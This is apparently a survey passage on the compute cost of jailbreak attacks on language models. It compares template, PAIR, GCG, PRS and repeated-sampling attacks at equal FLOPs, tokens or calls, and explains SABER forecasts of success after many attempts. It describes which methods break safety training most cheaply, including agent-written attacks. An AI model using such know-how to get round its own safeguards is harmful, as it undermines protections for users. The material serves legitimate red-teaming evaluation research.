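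The judge reads its text in a single pass, so it loads the weights only once. At 30% utilisation, its 32 TFLOPs take about a third of a second. Writing the verdict adds a little time, but the verdict can be a single word. The judge therefore accounts for 89% of the operations in the template step but only about 15% of the time.

If the target writes 50 replies in one batch, each fetch of the weights serves all 50, and the time per reply falls to about 0.04 seconds. Judging then takes most of the time as well as most of the operations. A FLOP count does not show whether the judge is the bottleneck, because that depends on how the tester generates the replies. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, judging took less time than generating the replies, even though the judge was larger than many of the targets.

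Some attacks are easier to batch than others. Repeated sampling can draw all its replies at once, but PAIR needs each reply to write the next prompt, so an attacker with one request cannot speed it up much by adding GPUs. An evaluator with 200 requests can run many PAIR searches in parallel. The attacker and the evaluator perform the same number of operations per request, but the attacker may wait much longer for a result than the evaluator's average time per request.

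Memory is a separate limit from compute. The three models in the PAIR example have 23 billion parameters together and need 46 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, not counting working memory. Ehghaghi and colleagues store their judge at 4 bits per parameter, which cuts its memory from 16 gigabytes to 4 but leaves its FLOP count unchanged. A 70-billion-parameter target needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it does not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) therefore reports each attack's peak memory as well as its time and number of rounds.

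The GPU-hours in *Risk Under Pressure* allow a rough test of how well operations predict time. The paper ran up to ten steps on each of 200 requests, or 2,000 steps if every request used all ten. At the costs in the example, the operations and the speeds they imply are:

| | Operations in 2,000 steps | Reported GPU-hours | Implied TFLOPs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 72,000 TFLOPs | 0.5 to 1 | 20 to 40 |
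| PAIR | 89,000 TFLOPs | 0.5 to 1 | 25 to 49 |
| GCG | 491,000 TFLOPs | 3 to 10 | 14 to 45 |

The speeds are similar, so the FLOP counts correctly predict that GCG takes several times as long as the other two attacks. They predict that it takes about 7 times as long as templates, but the reported hours allow anything from 3 to 20 times, too wide a range to check that figure. The test is also lenient, because the hours cover targets of different sizes and the attacks stop early on requests that they break. On an A100, these speeds would be 4% to 16% of the maximum, well below the usual assumption for training. At 30% utilisation, the template run would take about 13 minutes, but it actually took 30 to 60.

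### Models whose size is secret

The formula needs the number of parameters, which the developers of most commercial models do not publish. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give this as one reason to compare black-box attacks by the number of calls to the target. They also argue that different kinds of computation are not interchangeable for an attacker. Commercial services limit how often a customer can send requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones. An attack that runs its computation locally, on an attacker model, is much less exposed to these restrictions than one that uses the same amount on calls to the target.

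This is a good argument about attackers who use somebody else's service, but it matters much less to a developer testing its own model, who has no account to lose and pays for all the computation. Counting calls also brings back the problem that FLOPs were meant to solve, because an attack that does most of its computation between calls can have a low count. ReNeLLM needed the fewest target calls of the search attacks that He and colleagues tested, but it may rewrite a prompt several times with its attacker model before sending it. They therefore report attacker calls and target calls separately, without combining them.

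*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) measures cost by the average number of tokens per query. Unlike a count of calls, this distinguishes a short exchange from a long one. But the average is lower for an attack that needs 100 short queries than for one that needs two long ones, so readers also need the number of queries to compare total tokens. Token counts also don't account for the size of the model. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, a token took about 100 times as much computation in the judge as in the smallest target.

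### Work done before the count begins

Boreiko and colleagues count the FLOPs of every model used in an attack, including the judge if there is one. They point out that this still misses any work done beforehand. A table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs, because looking up an entry doesn't require running a model, however long the jailbreaks took to find. They give AutoDAN and PRS (an attack that searches by random token changes) as less extreme examples from their own comparison. Both start from text prepared in advance, so their FLOP counts are too low.

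Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made text is of limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against it. That may often be true, but patching can take a long time. In the comparison by Martignago and colleagues, GPTFuzzer probably did well because its older templates still worked on Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who finds such a template online gets it with almost no work. The work that went into developing the template matters more for estimating how hard it would be to find a replacement once the model's developer has blocked it.

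The GPU time spent training an attacker model is easy to convert into FLOPs. Human effort and the work of AI systems that design attacks are harder to include in the count.

*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to write and test new gradient-based attack programs. It then compared them with existing attacks, giving every attack the same number of FLOPs. This is a fair test of the finished programs, but it doesn't count the computation used to search for them, which can be large.

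In one experiment, the agent tried 100 versions against a safety filter, with a limit of 10^15 FLOPs per trial. The total was at most 10^17 FLOPs, a third of the 3 × 10^17 allowed for a single attack in the final comparison. In another experiment, the agent ran 100 trials on five test problems each, with a limit of 10^17 FLOPs. The total was at most 10^19 FLOPs if the limit covered all five problems together, or 5 × 10^19 if it applied to each one. These totals equal 100 and 500 attacks, respectively, at the limit used for the smaller of the two models in the final test.

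Neither total includes the computation the agent used to read results and write code. The formula cannot be used to estimate it because Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent also began with 33 published attacks and their results. When the researchers gave it only GCG and internet access, its best program did much worse. Its loss, a measure of how far the target model was from writing the desired text, was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full collection. Much of the agent's success therefore depended on years of earlier research, which none of the FLOP counts include.

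## Experiments that compare attacks at equal compute

Counting operations lets researchers compare how well very different attacks succeed with the same amount of computation. Two studies did this for the standard attacks and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that templates gave the most success for the compute and GCG the least. Boreiko and colleagues found that searches over individual tokens, including GCG, beat attacks that rely on a second language model. Separating success rate from success per unit of compute resolves much of the conflict.

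### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a template attack, PAIR and GCG on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar public set. Each attack had at most ten steps per request and stopped at its first success. They repeated every run with ten random seeds. They ran the attacks on ten models, which were four training stages of Tulu3, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three versions of Qwen3. On Qwen3-8B, they tried only prompts that GCG had found on another model.

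A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken so far against the average compute used per request. Suppose each step uses 20 TFLOPs per request, and an attack on 100 requests breaks 40 in the first step, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. Only unbroken requests go on to the next step, so 100 go through the first, 60 through the second and 40 through the third. The average compute over all 100 requests is therefore 20 TFLOPs after one step, 32 after two and 40 after three, and the curve reaches 40%, 60% and 70% at those points.

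Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers. The first, *compute to 50% risk*, is the average compute at the first point where the attack has broken at least half the requests, which is 32 TFLOPs in the example. If the attack doesn't break half the requests within ten steps, they record the value as infinite.

*Average efficiency* is meant to measure success per unit of compute. The paper defines it as the area under the curve divided by the total compute, but that would give an average success rate, not a rate per TFLOP. The published values instead fit the final ASR divided by the average total compute. For GCG on the third Tulu3 stage, the final ASR is 52% and the curve reaches 50% at 521 TFLOPs. Dividing 0.52 by 521 gives the published value of 0.0010 per TFLOP. If this reading is right, the inverse of average efficiency is the compute per success, including the compute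 used by failed attacks, which is 57 TFLOPs in the earlier example.

These are the results on HarmBench for the nine models that the researchers attacked directly:

| Model | TFLOPs to 50%: templates | PAIR | GCG | ASR after ten steps: templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, base | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu3 8B, SFT | 52.4 | not reached | not reached | 50% | 42% | 31% |
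| Tulu3 8B, DPO | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Tulu3 8B, RLVR | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 | 94% | 97% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 | 83% | 75% | 67% |

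The absolute totals are probably too low, but the comparisons between attacks are more reliable. On every model, templates needed the least compute to reach 50%. GCG needed the most on the models where it reached 50%.

The study gave each attack the same number of steps, so the curves cover very different ranges of compute. With an 8-billion-parameter target, ten template steps use about as much compute as one or two steps of GCG. Comparing the two attacks at equal compute therefore means comparing a finished template run with a GCG run that has barely started. A fairer test of GCG at higher compute budgets would give the template attack about 70 steps instead of ten, though the template attack would probably gain little from most of them because it chooses at random from a small set of templates.

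An attack that mostly fails can also have a high average efficiency. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5 0.5B and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B. The prompts worked for only 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. But searching on such a small model takes so little compute that the attack's efficiency on HarmBench was nearly four times that of GCG applied directly to Qwen2.5 7B, where the ASR was 73%. Such an attack may suit an attacker who needs any one of many requests to work, but it gives an evaluator a very loose lower bound.

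### Larger models

Increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs for GCG (20-fold), but only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs for templates (2.8-fold). The increases on JailbreakBench were almost the same, at 19.8-fold and 2.7-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG but nearly as vulnerable to templates as smaller ones.

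Much of the 20-fold rise comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model. This affects GCG far more than templates because the judge uses most of the compute in a template step. By the paper's formulas, a GCG step takes roughly 5 to 7 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the smallest one, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 times for a template step.

Dividing by these factors gives a rough estimate of the extra steps needed on the larger model: about 3 to 4 times as many for GCG and 2.3 to 2.5 times as many for templates. The published totals are in doubt, but the estimate suggests that the larger model was somewhat better at resisting both attacks. The 20-fold figure also includes the additional compute that the larger model uses per step, so it is the relevant figure for an attack's total compute, but it does not mean that the larger model was 20 times better at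 refusing.

### Later training can weaken a model

The four Tulu3 models come from successive stages of training one model. The base model was not trained to refuse requests, and all three attacks broke it on every request. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to imitate example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to favour the better of two replies, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

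The model was hardest to break after SFT, and the two later training stages removed some of its resistance. Template ASR rose from 50% after SFT to 67% after DPO and 90% after RLVR, and the compute needed to reach 50% risk fell by half. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO used too few adversarial examples and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards may have weakened refusals, but they ran no experiments to test these explanations. Testing an earlier checkpoint can therefore make the released model look safer than it is.

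Small differences in compute are less informative. On JailbreakBench, GCG had the same ASR after DPO and RLVR, the last two stages, but needed 483 TFLOPs to reach 50% after DPO and 494 after RLVR. The confidence intervals overlap widely and the order is reversed on HarmBench, although the paper calls the RLVR figure a notably higher barrier.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL shows a clearer reversal. It is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, and it was slightly harder to break with templates, which needed 24.5 TFLOPs to reach 50% instead of 21.2. PAIR's final ASR fell from 98% to 75%, although the ordinary model held up better at the smallest budgets. With GCG, however, the ASR rose from 36% to 67%. GCG never reached 50% on the ordinary model, but it did so on the safety-trained one after 189 TFLOPs. The reversal also appeared on JailbreakBench, where GCG's ASR rose from 28%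 to 63%. (The two benchmarks share some requests, so this is not a fully independent check.)

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the safety training, which used adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas GCG produces unnatural strings of tokens. That could explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the GCG runs were very short, so the difference might shrink or disappear in longer runs. Still, an evaluator who used only templates would have ranked these two models in the opposite order from one who used only GCG.

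The averages also don't show differences between types of request. Under the template attack on HarmBench, reaching 50% risk on SafeRL took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack was more successful per TFLOP on SafeRL than on the ordinary model.

### Comparing attacks under a limit on unusual text

Boreiko and colleagues compared five attacks on ten open models, using 300 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's judge. They also wanted the prompts to look natural, since a developer can easily filter out gibberish. They counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in one trillion tokens of text, and built a filter that rejects a prompt if the pairs in any run of eight tokens are, taken together, too rare. The threshold is set to accept 99.9% of ordinary text.

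The filter stopped the original version of PRS, the random search over tokens, completely. It also cut GCG's ASR to 3% or less on every model. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted all five attacks so that they would produce only text that the filter accepts. The average results were:

| Attack | Method | Original ASR, no filter | Adapted ASR, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random token changes, starting from ready-made text | 89% | 82% |
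| GCG | Token changes guided by gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search over whole prompts | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a second model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Fast search that adds tokens one at a time | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG kept most of their success under the filter, so their lead did not depend on producing gibberish. But on the first 50 requests against Llama 2 7B, the filter raised PRS's median compute from about 34,000 to 52,000 TFLOPs and lowered its ASR from 90% to 62%.

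Boreiko and colleagues measured the compute of each attack but did not equalise it. The attacks had different stopping rules, so their curves end at very different compute totals. Even so, PRS had the highest ASR, both for a given amount of compute and at the end of the attacks.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

GCG can have a higher ASR than PAIR and still need more compute per success, so the studies disagree less about GCG than their conclusions suggest. Boreiko and colleagues found a higher ASR for GCG on nine of their ten models, but they allowed it far more compute, with up to 500 steps for GCG and up to 60 prompts for PAIR. At the compute per step that Beyer and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B, a full run takes 165,000 TFLOPs for GCG and about 5,800 for PAIR. Dividing by the average ASRs gives roughly 590,000 TFLOPs per success for GCG and 45,000 for PAIR. Early stopping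 would change both figures, and the two studies used different attacker models, but GCG would probably still need much more compute per success.

The ten-step cap explains some of the difference in success rates. GCG tested at most 1,280 candidate changes per request in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared with up to 256,000 in the study by Boreiko and colleagues. The cap severely handicaps GCG because the method improves its text a little at a time. *Jailbreak Foundry* keeps each attack's published settings because a common budget may force a method to run in a way its designers did not intend, but its ASRs then reflect unequal budgets.

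But both attacks did much worse in the study with the larger budgets, which the cap cannot explain. GCG reached 54% in ten steps on the final Tulu3 model, but only 10% in up to 500 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model built from the same base. PAIR reached 75% or more on eight of the nine models in *Risk Under Pressure* with ten attempts, but averaged 13% in the other study with up to 60. The targets in that study must have been harder to break, or the scoring stricter.

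The choice of target models does not fully explain the difference either. He and colleagues report an ASR of 79.5% for PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 100 calls to the target, while Boreiko and colleagues report 4% on the same model. On Llama 3 8B, *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports 66% for PAIR and 44% for GCG, while Boreiko and colleagues report 2% and 9%. These last two studies both used HarmBench's requests and judge, so the judge cannot be the main cause of the gap on Llama 3 8B.

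The system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation, is a more likely cause. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model the safety instructions written for Llama 2, while Ehghaghi and colleagues mention no such instructions. These instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably. For example, Gemma-7B often began to comply and then refused, but only with the safety prompt. Neither study reports success rates for the same attacks with and without the prompt, so how much of the gap it explains is unknown.

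PAIR's results also depend on the attacker model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs and reports that more capable models are better attackers. When Hu and colleagues replaced their attacker, Gemma 3 27B, with the much older Vicuna 13B, their method's ASR on Claude 3.5 fell from 96% to 30.5%. A weak attacker probably isn't the main reason for PAIR's poor results here, because Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, which is not obviously weaker than the Qwen2.5-7B that Ehghaghi and colleagues used.

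Scoring probably inflated PAIR's success in *Risk Under Pressure*, because the judge was given only the rewritten prompt and the reply, not the original request. A PAIR attack could therefore count as successful even if the rewriting had made the request harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the final prompt was a question about how to share open-source software efficiently, and the judge counted ordinary advice on file sharing as a success. Boreiko and colleagues gave their judge the original request. They also labelled 2,000 replies by hand and found that the judge missed 18% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues report no comparable check of their judge.

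The main evidence for token search is PRS, which had three times the ASR of GCG. PRS starts from a ready-made template and a prepared string of tokens, so it is partly a template attack, the type that did best in *Risk Under Pressure*. Boreiko and colleagues did not test the template without the search, so their results cannot show how much the search added. The template may account for much of PRS's success. He and colleagues got 95.5% on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of eight templates and no search, close to the 97% that PRS achieved on that model. But ready-made text does not guarantee success, since AutoDAN also starts from it and averaged only 22%.

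Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than either suggests alone. On these older open models, good ready-made text is very effective for the compute it uses, and a long search can make it more effective. Starting a gradient search from scratch takes a lot of compute. Neither study shows that token search in general is more or less effective than rewriting by a second model at equal compute.

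### Equal tokens and equal calls

Researchers cannot run gradient searches or count FLOPs exactly on models behind a commercial service, so they need another way to give attacks equal budgets. Hu and colleagues' method asks an attacker model for many independent prompts at once, instead of refining one prompt over several rounds. They compared it with PAIR and with AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies as it runs. All three methods used Gemma 3 27B as the attacker. The researchers held constant either the number of calls to that model or the number of tokens, counting each output token as three input tokens.

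| Method | GPT-4o, equal calls | GPT-4o, equal tokens | Claude 3.5, equal calls | Claude 3.5, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-Zero | 98% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91% | 86.5% | 37.5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 39% | 28% | 22% |

Measuring compute in tokens instead of calls hurt PAIR the most. Its attacker model processes the earlier attempts before writing a new prompt, so each call uses more tokens than a call without that history. An equal number of calls therefore gave PAIR a larger token budget than the competing attack.

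Attacks compared at equal tokens may still not use equal compute. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts per request and tested each one on two smaller open models, with five replies from each. A 13-billion-parameter judge model then evaluated all 10,000 replies, and only the best 30 prompts went to the real target. Hu and colleagues do not say whether their equal-token comparison includes the smaller models and the judge. If it does not, the method could use several times the compute counted. The extra compute may be worthwhile for an attacker who wants to avoid sending suspicious prompts to a commercial service.

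He and colleagues fixed the number of calls to the target instead, and found that the best attack depends on that number, so testing at a single limit can mislead. They compared TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewrites at once, with an attack that sends randomly altered copies of the request. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for the random changes. After 100 calls, the random changes reached 96% and TAP 91.5%.

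In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) describe such crossings with curves that rise quickly at first and then level off. They measured the compute used by four types of attack, in FLOPs, across several model families, and fitted a curve to each attack's success rate. Each curve has a ceiling, which is the success rate that the attack approaches with unlimited compute, and a rate at which it approaches that ceiling. An attack that rises quickly to a low ceiling leads when given little compute and falls behind when given more. They also found that attacks based on prompting used compute more efficiently than those based on optimisation, in line with *Risk Under Pressure*.

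The ranking can change with the target model as well as the compute budget. The eight templates that did well on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 86% of JailbreakBench requests against gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, but on 33% against GPT-5 and 11% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP reached 43% against Claude with up to 20 calls. The small amount of compute that template attacks need on small open models is therefore poor evidence of how much they need on newer commercial ones.

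### What an equal budget can show about a model

Equal-compute experiments give an upper bound on the compute needed to break a model, because an attacker can always choose the working method that needs the least. By this measure, only the template column matters for most of the HarmBench results. SafeRL raised the lowest known compute for breaking half the requests from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, or about 16%. Its weakness to GCG does not lower that figure, since templates still take less compute. The weakness still matters because it shows that the safety training did not carry over to a type of input that a future attack might exploit with less compute.

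These experiments cannot give a lower bound on the compute needed to jailbreak a model. An infinite value in *Risk Under Pressure* means only that an attack had not succeeded on half the requests after ten steps. GCG had succeeded on 36% against Qwen3-4B by then, and a longer run might well have passed 50%. The results also depend on which attacks the researchers included. When *Claudini* compared 33 earlier methods at a fixed number of FLOPs, new methods written by AI agents scored higher than all of them.

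Separate curves also don't show how often the attacks break the same requests. On Tulu3 after SFT, the three attacks had ASRs of 50%, 42% and 31%. A suite that combined them could have an ASR anywhere from 50%, if the strongest attack broke every request that the others did, to 100%, if the attacks overlapped little. An evaluator needs results for each request to narrow that range, and neither *Risk Under Pressure* nor the study by Boreiko and colleagues reports a combined success rate.

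## Repeated sampling and forecasts from small samples

Many attacks use nearly all their compute to find a prompt, and then only a single reply to it is scored. That reply usually comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. Deployed chat models usually vary more in their replies, and a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If a prompt has a 3% chance of producing a harmful reply per attempt, a greedy test will probably record the attack as a failure, but an attacker who sends the prompt 50 times has a 78% chance of success.

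Beyer and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about as often with greedy replies (16.4% on average) as with single random ones (14.1%), a difference small enough to be chance. But one reply of either kind is too few. When they sent unmodified HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 12% with one random reply per request, 31% with 10, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. Researchers write ASR@N for the success rate when each request gets N attempts.

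Sampling more replies helps only if the replies can differ. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) drew 500 replies per request at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), and the attack success rate barely rose. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 draws in one of their own tests were the same attempt repeated, and they recommend counting distinct replies as a check.

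### Search steps or extra replies

Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the first 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every search step and sampled many replies to it, so they could calculate how well any mix of search steps and replies would have worked. The table shows the compute each search step used and the results for the two models without special defences.

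| Attack | Replies for the compute of one step | Gemma 3 1B: ASR@1 | ASR@50 | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR@1 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 | 18% | 44% | 12% | 36% |
| BEAST | 45 | 9% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| GCG | 92 | 25% | 73% | 32% | 65% |
| AutoDAN | 322 | 61% | 96% | 71% | 96% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 37% | 84% | 37% | 68% |

(The paper's separate list of operation counts implies slightly different ratios, such as 26 for PAIR and about 420 for AutoDAN.)

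A GCG run of 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B takes about 82,500 TFLOPs. Sampling fifty replies adds fewer than 200 TFLOPs, or about 0.2%. A tester can stop the search early and use some of the saved compute to sample replies. At best, this matched the original attack's success rate with about a hundredth of the FLOPs, and at equal FLOPs it raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Matching the original attacks took the least compute with 100 to 200 replies. Sampling all the replies at the end worked about as well as sampling them at intervals during the search. PAIR gained less than the other attacks because it already samples a reply at every step.

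These savings don't include the judge's compute. With the 8-billion-parameter judge from the earlier example, each extra reply would take about 36 TFLOPs instead of 4, so a GCG step would use as much compute as about 9 replies instead of 90. Sampling would still be the better use of compute in many cases, but by a much smaller margin. Beyer and colleagues note that running time falls by a similar share only if the replies are generated in batches.

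Repeated sampling does well partly because most of the searches improved their prompts very little. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found later prompts that worked better than the first one. GCG mainly made refusals rarer, and the replies that complied were about as harmful as before. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 replies to the unmodified requests gave an ASR of 46%, compared with 32% for GCG with one reply.

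Testing models that are harder to jailbreak still requires a search for attack prompts. The study included a version of Llama 2 7B trained to refuse even after it has begun to comply. On that model, sampling 1,000 replies to the unmodified requests gave an ASR of 9%, while GCG with 50 replies reached 37%.

More replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 replies that the judge had scored as harmful. They agreed with 59% of its verdicts on greedy replies, and with 54% where it had flagged only one of the many replies to a request. After correcting for such errors, the paper puts GCG's ASR on Llama 3.1 8B at 62% with 50 replies and 25% with one. The 25% looks too high, since 59% of the uncorrected 32% is 19%. The 62% may be too high as well, because the correction treats the judge's errors as independent, and a judge may well repeat the same mistake across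 replies to one request.

### When more replies change the ranking

Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B under GCG when one reply is sampled per request, with an attack success rate of 25% compared with 32%, but less safe when 50 are sampled, at 73% compared with 65%. Beyer and colleagues explain that Gemma is more prone to rare but severely harmful replies, which a single sample usually misses.

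With 100 requests, gaps of 7 and 8 points could each be due to chance. But the paper's GCG results after 250 steps show the same reversal, with a wider gap at one reply (20% against 37%) and a similar one at 50 (87% against 79%). REINFORCE-GCG also fits the pattern, since the two models tie at one reply and Gemma is 16 points worse at 50. The order does not change under PAIR, where Gemma is weaker at both counts, or under BEAST, where Llama is.

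Any proxy test that ranks models on one reply each may accurately measure how often a single attempt succeeds and still rank the models in the wrong order for an attacker who tries 50 times.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ADV-LLM, the trained attacker model, with an attack that makes small random changes to a request's text. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had an ASR of 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

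### How SABER forecasts a large number of attempts

Measuring ASR@1,000 on 159 requests takes 159,000 replies, and a tester has to repeat this for every model and attack. Feng and colleagues developed SABER to predict the result from about a tenth as many replies. It has three parts: a success probability for each request, a distribution of those probabilities, and a formula for how the share of unbroken requests falls with more attempts.

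If every attempt at a request succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. The average failure chance across many requests shrinks much more slowly, because some requests are far harder than others. Suppose one request has *p* = 50% and another has *p* = 0.1%. Ten attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once on the first but have only a 1% chance of doing so on the second, so the expected ASR@10 is about 50%. Using the average *p* of 25% in the formula would give 94%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this spread in difficulty can turn exponential curves for single requests into a power law for the whole set.

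SABER describes the spread with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1). A value of α below 1 makes the curve climb steeply towards zero, which means that many requests almost never yield a harmful reply. The expected share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution:

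1 − ASR@*N* = ∫ (1 − *p*)^*N* × *p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1) d*p* ÷ B(α, β)

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and B(α, β), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The two powers of (1 − *p*) combine, so the integral has the same form as B with β + *N* in place of β:

1 − ASR@*N* = B(α, β + *N*) ÷ B(α, β)

For large *N*, this is approximately *C* × *N*^(−α), where *C* depends on α and β but not on *N*. The exponent is −α because the requests still unbroken after *N* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*N*, and for large *N* the share of a Beta distribution below 1/*N* is roughly proportional to (1/*N*)^α.

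The constant *C* cancels if the tester has already measured the ASR at a smaller number of attempts, *n*. Dividing the formula for *N* by the formula for *n* gives the version that Feng and colleagues call "anchored":

1 − ASR@*N* = (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

For example, suppose that ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4. The share of unbroken requests after 1,000 attempts is 0.40 × (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.4 = 0.40 × 0.398 = 0.16, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is about 84%. With α = 0.2 it would be 75%, and with α = 0.8 it would be 94%. A larger α therefore means faster growth. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

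The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts would break a given share of requests. In the example, reaching 95% would take about 18,100 attempts, but only 6,400 if α were 0.5. Small errors in α therefore matter much more in this direction.

### Estimating α from 100 attempts

The simplest way to forecast is to take each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, which Feng and colleagues use as their baseline. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets *p* = 0, so the baseline predicts that it will never break. But a request with *p* = 1% has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and it would almost certainly break within 1,000.

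SABER instead chooses the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, allowing for chance variation in each count. A count of zero is then evidence that *p* is low, but it does not fix the estimate at zero. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the same kind of fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They also recommend giving more of the attempts to the hardest requests, which account for nearly all the growth at high *N*. In simulations this helped most when there were a few hard requests and many easy ones, but they could not clearly isolate its effect on real data.

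Feng and colleagues tested SABER on three attacks, two target models and two judges, using 159 HarmBench requests. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates and then forecast ASR@1,000 from random samples of 100. The results for GPT-4.1-mini as the target were:

| Attack | Judge | Measured ASR@1,000 | SABER | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
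| ADV-LLM | HarmBench | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 70.0% | 58.9% |
| Random text changes | HarmBench | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4% | 97.9% | 90.3% |

(Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker model trained to reason about how to rewrite a request.)

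Across all twelve combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the individual errors.

The average error makes SABER look slightly more accurate than it is, because the true ASR was above 98% in five of the twelve combinations, which left little room for error. Its average error on the other seven was 2.3 points. That is still very good for a tenth of the attempts, but the errors look larger when compared with the share of requests on which the attacks failed. For Jailbreak-R1 against Llama 3.1 8B, with HarmBench's judge, SABER predicted that the attack would fail on 3.6% of requests, but it failed on only 1.3%. Nine of the twelve forecasts underestimated the ASR, so a developer should not treat them as cautious estimates.

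Forecasts from smaller samples were also fairly accurate. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. With about 800 attempts in total, 10 attempts on each of 80 requests gave slightly better forecasts than 5 on each of 159 or 20 on each of 40.

### When the model does not apply

The derivation holds only if every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Random text changes meet this condition, but PAIR does not, because it uses each failure to write the next prompt. If an attacker learns from failures, *p* rises during the attack, and a forecast from the early attempts will probably be too low. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks for this reason. An attacker can also switch to a different method, and data from the first method can't be used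 to forecast how well the second will work.

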